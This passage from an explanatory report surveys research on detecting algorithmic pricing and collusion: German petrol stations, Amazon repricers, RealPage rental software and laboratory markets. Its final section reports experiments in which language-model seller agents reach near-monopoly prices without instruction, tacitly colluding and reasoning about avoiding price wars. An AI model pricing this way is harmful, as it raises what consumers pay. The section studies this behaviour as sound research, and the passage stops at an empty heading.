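Clark and Ershov, two of the four economists, summarised the final study in 2023. The study kept the number of price changes and the speed of response to rivals, dropped the average size of changes, and added two markers that measure how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. These new markers are closer to what the suppliers said their products did. Dropping size also removed a likely source of false positives, because when a station starts splitting one large price cut into several small ones, that single change alters both the number and the average size of its price changes.

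Assad and colleagues had no station whose software they knew, so they could not show in any version that the list of adopters was more accurate than the one before. The finding that margins rise when rivals both adopt survived every change of definition, which counts in its favour. But all the versions share the same price data and basic method, so a flaw in either could affect them all. The headline figure is also unsettled, since MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, advertised a talk by Ershov that gave the rise in small markets as 30%.

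### How many stations chance would flag

Two markers will sometimes break within four weeks of each other by coincidence. The following benchmark is only an illustration, and Assad and colleagues did not calculate it. Suppose that each marker's break is equally likely to fall in any of *W* weeks, and that the markers are independent. There are *W*² possible pairs of weeks, of which 9*W* − 20 are no more than four weeks apart, so the probability of a coincidence is

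(9*W* − 20) / *W*² = 970 / 12,100 ≈ 8% for *W* = 110.

Three markers form three pairs. Treating the pairs as independent, the probability that at least one coincides is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Four markers form six pairs, which raises it to about 39%. (An exact count gives 23% and 41%.)

Many stations had no rival within a kilometre and therefore only two markers. The 5,646 stations with a response time had three markers and the remaining 7,300 or so had two, so chance alone would flag about 1,850 stations, or 14% of those tested. Assad and colleagues flagged 3,323. If the benchmark's assumptions were right, about half of their adopters would be false positives. The eight-week window looks even worse, since chance would flag about a quarter of stations and the September version flagged about 30%.

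The published study flagged 20% of stations, fewer than chance alone should flag with four markers under this benchmark. Perhaps many breaks in the new markers weren't significant and so weren't counted, or different markers tend to break at different times of year. Either way, the share of stations flagged is very weak evidence that any of them had software.

The December 2020 version allows a rough check on the benchmark. By the end of 2016, before the software supposedly became widely available, the test had covered about 28 weeks and flagged an average of 4.3% of stations at the five largest brands. At that pace, it would flag about 17% over the full 110 weeks, not far from the 14% expected by chance. Some of those early flags may be real, because suppliers could have sold software in Germany before 2017. But the share then rose to 21% by the end of 2017, much faster than before.

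The break dates are better evidence than the number of flags, because chance explains a large number of flags quite well but doesn't explain why so many fall in the period when the software reportedly arrived. Chance breaks should be spread fairly evenly over the 110 weeks, so roughly 24% of them should fall in spring and summer 2017, a period of about 26 weeks. More than half of the adopters' break dates fell in that period. Separately from the price data, the German trade magazine *Tankstop* reported in December 2017 that a2i's software had been available since that summer.

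German petrol pricing probably did change in mid-2017, but it is less clear that the two-marker rule identified the stations where it changed. Nearly half of all breaks in the number of price changes fell in those months, while breaks in the size of changes were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. Even if the two kinds of break were unrelated within each station, close to half of the cases where they coincided would therefore fall in mid-2017, and the actual share was not much higher. Stations of the same brand also tend to change together, so thousands of flags might reflect only a few decisions at headquarters.

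### Whether the software raised margins

In a simple comparison with controls for each station and month, Assad and colleagues found no change in average margins after adoption. They did not trust this result because adopters differed from other stations. For example, adopters were in more densely populated areas and had more competitors. Better-managed stations might also be more likely to buy software.

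They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other connection to its margin. Their instrument was the share of other stations in the same brand that they had labelled as adopters. A brand's headquarters can make adoption more likely by subsidising equipment and training staff, but it is unlikely to choose a national policy because of conditions at one station. When the brand's share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's probability of being an adopter rose by about 6.5 points. Using only the variation in adoption predicted by the brand's share, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or 9%.

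The most persuasive evidence comes from postcodes with two stations. Margins did not change significantly when only one station adopted pricing software, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both did. Most of this rise appeared more than a year after the second adoption, a delay that Assad and colleagues interpret as the time the algorithms needed to learn tacit collusion. Stations also became about 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase, as one would expect if the software had made undercutting unprofitable. Random labelling errors would not obviously produce an effect that appears only when both stations are labelled as adopters.

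Rivals' reactions to an adopter are also unlikely to explain the pattern. If such reactions often caused rivals to be flagged, stations in the same postcode would usually be flagged together. Only one station was ever flagged in 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets, compared with about 100 where both were.

Those 100 or so markets are a small basis for a national conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around 3.2 cents runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or a rise of 10% to 66%. The contrast with local monopolies is also uncertain. Margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with competitors and showed no significant rise at stations without a competitor in their postcode, but the estimate for monopolies is so imprecise that it is also compatible with a gain of 0.9 cents.

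Assad and colleagues argue that their estimates are lower bounds, because labelling real adopters as non-adopters makes the two groups look more alike. This is true of a simple comparison, but with an instrument, random errors in a yes-or-no label usually make the estimated effect of adoption too large. The errors weaken the measured link between the brand and the station's adoption, and the method divides by that link. The results on undercutting may reflect this. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. The estimated fall once both stations had adopted for more than a year was 21 percentage points, which is impossible from a base of 10%. The estimate's margin of error includes possible values, but the result is a reason for caution about the size of the other effects.

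A more basic weakness is that the instrument cannot distinguish new software from any other change a brand makes across its stations. If headquarters orders more frequent price changes and higher margins everywhere, the stations' markers will break together, and both the brand's share of "adopters" and its margins will rise, even if no station has installed new software.

A change in pricing policy may explain some of the structural breaks attributed to software in 2016. In 2015, Shell guaranteed loyalty-card holders that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Shell and Aral, the two largest brands, then began to raise prices sharply around midday, and smaller brands followed. In mid-2016, the size of price changes and the response time both shifted abruptly at some stations, which was enough to label them as adopters of pricing software. About 67% of these stations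 belonged to Shell or Aral, and Assad and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may have been responsible. Their main results held when they removed every market with a Shell station and, separately, every Aral station. These checks address the known guarantee, but another brand could have changed its policy without announcing it.

Assad and colleagues also tried two other instruments. When they replaced a station's own brand with a random one, the effect disappeared, which suggests that a nationwide trend was not responsible. The availability of fast broadband, which cloud-based software needs, also gave a positive effect. However, they reported in September 2020 that this estimate was five times as large as the main one, so it supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

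### The supplier's denial

The documentary evidence for the software's arrival is weaker than the statistics might suggest. In September 2020, the economists wrote that they had "direct anecdotal evidence" of a2i's availability and adoption in Germany, citing the advertisements in *Tankstop*. By December they had spoken to the company, and a footnote in the December version reports a2i's position that, despite the advertisements, it was never active in the German market.

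The company had a reason to play down its role in a market where economists suspected collusion. But a2i would know whether anybody in Germany had bought its product, while an advertisement shows only that somebody offered it. The denial also weakens the argument from timing, because a2i's launch was the most specific event anyone had tied to the summer of 2017. The remaining evidence is more general: Kalibrate began to distinguish algorithmic from rule-based pricing on its website in mid-2017, and several newspapers wrote about the technology that year. Kalibrate also had contracts with two brands in Germany, but it had announced one of them in 2014, and stations that installed software before 2016 would have shown no break in the data.

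If a2i is telling the truth, the breaks may still have come from similar software sold by other suppliers, or they may have had a different cause, and the price data fit both explanations.

Other writers have tended to leave out the uncertainty. Oxera, an economic consultancy, wrote in *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020) that a2i started serving German stations in 2017 and that about 30% of stations had adopted pricing software by mid-2018. It called the second figure an estimate, but the figure was the share of stations flagged by the break test. The economists themselves, Assad, Clark and colleagues, were more careful in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), where they described the software as "supposedly introduced in 2017".

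### Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement

The German results have also become the main example for a proposed legal test. Competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier may have agreed to do so to raise prices, or each may have wanted a better product. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, argues that the supplier would design the software differently in the two cases, and that it should be possible to tell from prices which case applies.

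A supplier can charge a firm at most what the software adds to the firm's profit. If the software sets high prices for all its users, they earn more, but a firm without it gains even more by undercutting them. High prices therefore make the software less valuable to a firm that decides independently, and the supplier does better by keeping the average price at the competitive level and helping its customers respond to changes in demand. If the firms have agreed to adopt together, none of them plans to stay out and undercut the rest, so the supplier maximises their joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

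In Harrington's model, a firm that charges *p* while its rivals charge *P* on average sells *a* − *bp* + *dP* units. The strength of demand, *a*, varies around an average of μ, and each unit costs *c*. If firms adopt independently, the average price is

(μ + *bc*) / (2*b* − *d*),

which does not depend on how many firms adopt. If they adopt by agreement, the average price rises with the share of adopters. With *b* = 2, *d* = 1, μ = 300 and no costs, numbers chosen only to show the pattern, independent adopters charge 100 on average whatever their share. Adopters with an agreement charge 117 when half the market has joined and 150 when all of it has.

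An authority would apply the test by checking whether adopters' prices rise with the share of firms that have adopted, after allowing for costs and other influences. Harrington intends the result to support other evidence of an agreement, or to help authorities decide where to investigate. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of the work, suggests apartment rentals, petrol and hotels as possible markets.

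Harrington presents the German study as proof that the test is workable, because the study found higher prices where more stations had adopted pricing software. But Assad and colleagues attribute this pattern to tacit collusion, which the algorithms learned without any agreement. If they are right, a market can fail Harrington's test even when nobody has broken the law. Harrington avoids this problem by assuming that the supplier designs the pricing rule, so his model leaves out programs that learn to keep prices high while competing with each other.

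The German market fits the model poorly in other respects. The model has one supplier, whereas nobody knows which suppliers the German stations used, and a2i denies Harrington's statement that they widely adopted its software. Harrington also notes that the test does not apply to markets with two firms, because an agreement there must include both and the share of adopters cannot vary. Much of the German evidence came from two-station markets.

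In a legal case, an authority could obtain the supplier's customer list, and Harrington expects that to be straightforward. Without the list, it would have to infer adoption from prices and then use the same prices to judge the effect of adoption. Any unrelated change that affected both the markers of adoption and the price level could look like evidence of an agreement.

### A census of pricing software

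Assad and colleagues recommended that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, and Clark and Ershov repeated the call in 2023. Their main reason was that the concerns differ depending on whether competitors use the same program. A shared program could coordinate its customers' prices directly, while separate programs would have to reach high prices by reacting to each other.

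A census of petrol stations could also settle whether the break test works. It would need to record when each station installed its pricing software, who supplied it, and whether prices took effect without a person's approval. The approval record matters because even a perfect match between breaks and installation dates would show only that a station had the software, not that the software set prices without approval.

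Researchers can already test part of the method on events with known dates. *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (2026) uses Italian fuel prices, because the government cut fuel duty by 25 cents a litre on 22 March 2022 and restored it in two steps by 1 January 2023. Tax changes this large should be much easier to find than a new pricing habit at one station, so misdating them would cast serious doubt on the method, which might still fail in Germany even if it dated them correctly.

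The census would be useful even if it covered only a sample of the 16,000 stations. With installation records for 300 randomly chosen adopters, and confirmation from 300 randomly chosen non-adopters that they had never used pricing software, an authority could estimate the test's power and false-positive rate to within about six percentage points each.

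## Amazon sellers and American landlords: pricing software in real markets

Three computer scientists inferred which Amazon sellers used pricing software by checking how closely each seller's prices followed those of rivals. Two economists used press releases and archived web pages to find out which American landlords had bought such software, so they could study its effect on rents.

### Sellers who track their rivals

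Amazon puts all offers of the same product on one page and picks one seller for the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button. About 82% of sales go through it. A low price matters most in that choice, so sellers watch each other's prices closely, and many pay a repricing service to do it. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices* describes how a seller typically chooses a target, such as the lowest price on offer, and an amount to go above or below it.

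Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tried to identify the sellers who used such software. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, for twelve weeks in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They then compared each seller's prices with three targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

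ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of observations, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the seller's and the target's price ranks at time *i*, with each one's prices ranked separately from lowest to highest. If the two prices always rise and fall together, ρ is 1. Chen and colleagues flagged a seller if ρ was at least 0.7 for any target, the correlation was significant at the 5% level, and the seller had changed the product's price at least 20 times.

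This method flagged 543 sellers, who made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed a price at least 20 times. The threshold of 20 changes was a judgement, based on where the number of flagged sellers stopped falling steeply as the threshold rose. A threshold of 10 would have flagged 918 sellers.

Chen and colleagues had no list of real software users to compare with, so all their checks were indirect. They plotted examples in which a flagged seller quickly matched each new lowest price. About 70% of the sellers who tracked the lowest price stayed within a dollar of it. Some who tracked Amazon's price charged 15–30% more than Amazon did, which is consistent with a formula that adds Amazon's commission of around 15%. Flagged sellers also offered a product for a median of 30 days, compared with 15 for the others, and had far more customer feedback. Sellers who pay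 for software probably look like this, but so do diligent sellers who check prices by hand.

### What the correlation rule detects

On Amazon, speed was a misleading sign of automation, though it is usually the best one. When Chen and colleagues checked five products every minute for three days, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these were probably not real price changes. Amazon's servers could take 15 minutes to all update to a new price, and the old one sometimes reappeared in the meantime. The researchers opened their own seller account, changed prices at known times and found that shoppers could not buy at the outdated price. Checking every 25 minutes avoided much of this problem, but it made a two-second reaction look the same as a twenty-minute one.

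Twenty changes is also a low threshold for identifying automation. It averages one change every four days in the 2014 data and one every two days in the 2015 data, which a person could easily manage for a few products. Some flagged sellers changed prices hundreds of times a day, and they must have used software.

The correlation is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues suggested. ρ depends only on whether the two prices are high and low at the same times, so a high ρ doesn't show that they change at the same moments, although Chen and colleagues wrote that it does. If a toy is going out of fashion and two sellers each cut its price by hand every few days, ρ will be close to 1 even if neither looks at the other's price. The significance test adds little, because a ρ of 0.7 passes it with only nine independent observations, and prices recorded every 25 minutes are far from independent. ρ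 also doesn't show who is following whom, so a person whose prices a program copies gets the same score as the program.

Most of the 543 sellers probably did use software, given how easy it was to buy. But the rule is best at finding the simplest software. A one-line instruction to match the lowest price scores almost perfectly, as would an AI agent that had learned to do the same. An agent that set prices from its own sales records might not be flagged.

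### Repricers that push prices back up

Leon Musolff had better data for *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, because a repricing company's records showed when sellers switched on its software. Those dates can be used to test one of the markers used in Germany, frequent price changes. Musolff followed 27,314 offers, each of them one seller's listing of one product. On the day of activation, a typical offer went from about 1.8 different prices a day to 2.9, a rise of about 59%. Two months later it was back down to about 2.2. The marker is therefore real, but the change was small enough in absolute terms that an investigator looking for superhuman activity would have missed many of these sellers.

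Sellers who activated the software eventually cut their own prices by 17%, and market prices fell by 10%. Most of them had chosen to undercut their rivals, and two programs that undercut each other soon push the price down to cost. To avoid this, repricing companies developed "resetting", in which the program undercuts until the price reaches a floor, then jumps to a ceiling and waits for the rival to follow. A rival program that always stays just below the lowest competing price will raise its price too. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that resetting eventually raised both market prices and competitors' prices by 11.4%.

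Simple rules can in theory produce very high prices this way. In Musolff's model, the seller who resets does best with a ceiling *u* and a floor *l* that are equally profitable. If profits also fall off symmetrically on either side of the monopoly price *p*ₘ, then

*p*ₘ = (*u* + *l*) / 2,

so the average price over the cycle is the one a monopolist would charge. For example, if shoppers buy 20 − *p* units at price *p* and the product costs nothing to supply, a monopolist would charge 10. A cycle that falls from 16 to 4 earns 64 at either end and averages 10. The sellers never communicate, and neither program learns anything.

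Musolff also had to identify these cycles from prices alone, and chose a strict rule to limit false positives. A cycle counts only if it has at least seven consecutive price cuts between peaks and belongs to a run of at least four cycles. The rule misses some real cycles, for instance when Amazon's servers are slow and several cuts show up as one.

Musolff had no ground truth for cycles, so he relied on the fact that a cycle takes two sellers. When the rule detected at least one cycling offer for a product, it detected two 35% of the time. By a rough calculation, independent noise would produce this only about 1% of the time. Most of the detected cycles are therefore probably real, but the rule often detected one seller cycling with no visible partner. Cycling was rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer.

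Repricing companies advertise the purpose of resetting to sellers. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, quotes companies that promise to "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7". It reports no obvious sharing of sensitive data between their customers.

### High prices without matching prices

Differences in how quickly sellers update prices can raise prices too. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers. Two could change their prices at any hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly.

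MacKay also co-wrote *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which explains why this matters. A retailer that reprices once a week knows that a faster rival will undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by cutting and sets a high price. The faster retailer then charges slightly less, but still more than it would if both repriced at the same speed. The article gives the example of three websites selling the same pack of Allegra for $17, $14 and $13. A shopper would take this for healthy competition, although all three prices may be above the competitive level.

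Many cartel screens would miss this because the retailers' prices differ, no retailer starts a price war to punish another, and each company is doing what is best for itself. Timestamps can show that one retailer has faster software, but not that shoppers are paying more because of it.

### Landlords who announced their software

RealPage, an American property-software company, recommends rents to apartment managers. It says its software relies less on competitors' rents than on a building's own supply and demand, so Chen and colleagues' rule would be of little use here.

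Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified users of pricing software through archived surveys from an industry conference, the software companies' announcements of new customers, and web searches, so they did not need to infer who used it. They recorded which product each management company had adopted and when, then matched this to annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, managers had adopted pricing software for about a quarter of the buildings, which held 34% of the apartments. The twenty largest management companies were all adopters.

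A list like this can omit companies that never announced anything. To check for that, Calder-Wang and Kim used RealPage's published totals to estimate that 2.55 million apartments in those areas should have had its software in 2019. Their list had 2.42 million. The totals are close, which is reassuring, but missing and wrongly included buildings could partly cancel out. The rent data also gave only each building's manager in 2019, so some buildings may have adopted the software later than the list implies.

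The list shows who had the software, but not whether it acted autonomously. A person was formally in charge, since managers can either accept the recommended rents or review them, but managers reportedly accept 80–90% of recommendations.

### Better forecasts or joint pricing

Rents could rise after landlords adopt pricing software even without coordination, because the software might help each landlord react faster to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim found good evidence that it did. During the 2008–2010 recession, when coordination would have kept rents up, adopters charged lower rents than similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments. In the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies.

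Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods to test whether the software also coordinates its users' rents. If it only improves forecasts, adopters' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. If it coordinates its users, rents should rise while occupancy falls, because a larger group loses fewer tenants to outsiders when it raises rents. They found higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used the same product, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement is also based on whether prices rise with adoption.

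They therefore estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments, and used the results to compare two kinds of behaviour. In their model, landlord *f* maximises

Π*f* + τ × Σ Π*g*,

where Π*f* is the landlord's own profit and the sum covers other landlords with the same software. If τ is 0, each landlord cares only about its own profit. If τ is 1, they set rents as one company would. Each value of τ implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives an implied cost. Under the right value, these costs should have nothing to do with things that affect only markups, such as how many similar buildings compete for the same tenants. If landlords' costs seem to be higher wherever they face less competition, the model has probably mistaken markup for cost.

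A positive result favours joint pricing, and one above 1.96 is statistically significant.

| Landlords tested for joint pricing | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users of RealPage's own software | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| Users of LRO, a rival product | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| Users of both products, after RealPage bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

The test found no significant sign that the two groups coordinated before the purchase. This supports the view that the shared software was responsible, because landlords colluding by other means would have had no reason to sort themselves by supplier.

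The estimated effect was an extra $25 a month per apartment in 2019. It is modest because landlords who use the software still compete with everyone else. When tenants leave a building in the data because of its rent, about 79% go to housing outside the data. Across 4.2 million apartments, $25 a month is about $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated a much higher average of $70 a month, so the size of the effect is far less certain than the test results might suggest.

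The test compares only two models, and neither allows for a landlord who leaves an apartment empty this month in the hope of a better tenant next month. A critique in PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb (one of the economists behind the frozen perch study), Tschantz and Sokol, argues that the option to wait is valuable when a building has a fixed number of apartments. Software that helped landlords judge when to wait could raise rents and vacancies without any coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim think this option matters less for year-long leases than for hotel rooms or flights, which is plausible but hard to verify with annual data.

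Shared information is another possible explanation. If the software pools landlords' private data, that data may change the rent each landlord sets, even if they are still competing. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to find the range of rents that shared information could explain, however much is shared. Only rents outside that range would point to collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim both worked on this paper, so they evidently don't consider their first test conclusive.

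### The evidence in the RealPage cases

When the US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, it had evidence that rent data alone could not provide. Its complaint described how the company's main products drew on confidential lease data from competing landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim quote the complaint's statement that LRO, by contrast, "does not require the same type and quantity" of such data. The department also had people's remarks, including one from a landlord who said the software used other subscribers' proprietary data to suggest rents and added, "That's classic price fixing".

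RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The terms mostly concern data. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential information to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on that information only once it is at least a year old. In February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim reported that cases by state attorneys general and against other suppliers, such as Yardi, were continuing.

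Tenants had sued earlier, and their case shows that parallel prices alone are weak evidence in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs who allege an agreement have needed more than parallel behaviour even to get past the first stage. Sethi (2026) explains in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that this is partly because parallel conduct is ambiguous and a ban on tacit collusion would also deter efficient behaviour. Sethi thinks these objections do not apply to algorithms and that the law could reach them, but courts have not applied it that way.

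In 2023, the judge in the tenants' case allowed the claims about apartments to proceed. The court found it most persuasive that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that competitors had to do the same. A landlord who expected nothing in return would have little reason to share such data. The judge still declined to treat the arrangement as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the reasons, including the landlords' staggered adoption, the lack of direct communication between them and their freedom to reject recommendations. The tenants would therefore have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition.

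Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost on a similar claim about software from Rainmaker, which had owned LRO. The trial court found no plausible agreement among the hotels. They had adopted the software at different times, and the complaint did not show that they received each other's confidential data through it. The hotels also won on appeal in August 2025. The Cato Institute (2026) describes both disputes as "hub-and-spoke" cases, in which a supplier allegedly links competitors who never deal with each other directly.

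Simple software can be part of an ordinary conspiracy. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing their prices (Fisher, 2025). He and other sellers had agreed to coordinate prices and used algorithms to do it. The crime was the agreement between people, which the prices alone might not have revealed.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Chen and colleagues noticed that Amazon itself seemed to use pricing software. On one product, Amazon matched the lowest price when that price was above about $9 and charged slightly more when it was below. The researchers could not tell why.

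The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had access to Amazon's internal records when it sued the company in September 2023. According to its complaint, an algorithm called Project Nessie predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would follow. It raised those prices and kept them high once the other shops had matched them. The FTC alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion, and that Amazon switched the program off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when more people were watching its prices.

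Amazon says the FTC has misdescribed the program. The company says it meant Nessie to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the program years ago. In 2025, the court scheduled the trial for February 2027.

Amazon may have chosen which products' prices to raise because those prices were too low, or because it expected rivals to follow. In both cases, Amazon would sometimes raise a price and other shops would follow, so even complete price records would not show which explanation is right, but the program's code and the instructions given to its designers might. Price records could show how often other shops followed and what shoppers paid as a result. Chen and colleagues' data could not have shown this, because they recorded prices only on Amazon and the shops that followed were elsewhere.

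## Laboratory markets: prices set by people and by AI agents

In a laboratory market, the experimenter chooses whether people or programs set the prices, and so knows which did. Economists have used such markets to study whether AI agents charge more than people do, and why agents often charge high prices without being told to collude. An investigator can recognise agents from prices alone only if their prices differ enough from people's.

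### Q-learning and the forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market that many later experiments have copied. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make, and in every round the sellers simultaneously choose their own price from 15 options. They would charge about 1.47 if they competed for a single round, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93.

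Each seller is a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error and knows nothing about demand or its rival at the start. It keeps a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future profit from charging price *a* when last round's two prices were *s*. There are 225 possible pairs of prices and 15 choices after each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

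new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, and the last term is the best estimate in the table for the new pair of prices, *s*′. The learning rate α, usually 0.15, sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, 0.95, discounts future profit. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best next estimate is 5.2, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

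The program picks prices at random at first, because it can learn about a price only by trying it. Random choices become rarer over time, but with the main settings they still make up about 14% of choices after 500,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π̄ is the average profit once the programs have settled, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit under monopoly. Two programs captured 85% of the gain, three captured 64% and four captured 56%.

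High profits could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both continue. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off. The economists concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

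Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 new pairs of pricing programs and got the same response to a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point, so they would have returned there after any disturbance.

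Calvano and colleagues partly answered this in 2020. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which is not obviously what a system drifting back to its resting point would do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a strict rule might also punish any departure from the usual price, including a rise. Their stronger evidence is about profit. They calculated that the best series of prices each program could have charged against its partner's fixed strategy would have raised profits by 17.5% on average (10.4% in five pairs trained by the original stopping rule). The punishment therefore makes a one-round cut unprofitable, but a better-planned cut can still raise profits. A partner that went on learning might have removed this opportunity, but on the evidence so far, prices stayed high largely because the programs had stopped trying alternatives.

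### How long the learning takes

The original programs needed between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. German petrol stations averaged about nine price changes a day after the breaks that Assad and colleagues attributed to software. At that pace, 400,000 rounds would take more than 120 years, so if German algorithms learned tacit collusion in about a year, they learned it in some other way.

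Pricing programs could have learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in some runs. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first. But what Q-learning programs learn with one partner transfers badly to others. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs and allowed no further learning, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

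*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, so studies of Q-learning are better evidence of what is possible than of what shops do.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two agents built on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each round, the model received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, and the notes it wrote to itself the round before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program.

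The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that profit was the goal, while the second pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but were much higher under the first, where total profits were close to a monopoly's. A shopkeeper could innocently write either set, and an investigator with only price data couldn't see the instructions. The results also held for GPT-5.2 in a later version of the study.

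The models often wrote about avoiding a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether this text affected its prices. In a test that could not be run on a human manager, they reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and restarted the market from there. The model then charged substantially more.

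In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that differ from each other, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one agent had short-sighted instructions, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. When an agent faced a Q-learning program, the premium was 8% if the program kept learning and 2% if it did not. But pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left the premium at 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. With more agents of the same kind, the premium fell to 11% for four and 3% for five.

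*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is the most detailed study of mixed markets. Lee put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest current models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Share of the gain from collusion | Average price | Runs that settled |
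|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitors would have, but their customers didn't benefit. In most runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left the market.

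Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Gemini opened high and stopped cutting early, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices than the other models would have reached. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. The evidence for any other single mixture is weak, given how many Lee tested.

After round 30, Claude sellers changed their prices in only 3% of rounds and Gemini sellers in 8%, compared with 23% for GPT and 27% for DeepSeek. Looking for frequent price changes, one of the markers in the German study, would therefore have been a poor way to detect the two models that colluded best. Agents in a real market would probably change prices more often, because costs and demand never changed in Lee's.

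The opening prices look more promising as a marker. All 220 Gemini sellers started at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. An investigator who knew this and the sellers' instructions could have identified the model from a single opening price. But every seller had the same instructions, and a different cost or price limit would presumably have led to different opening prices. People also tend to choose round numbers. And four rivals that open at the same price look like a cartel, although a shared model is enough to explain the matching prices.

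### People and algorithms in the same market

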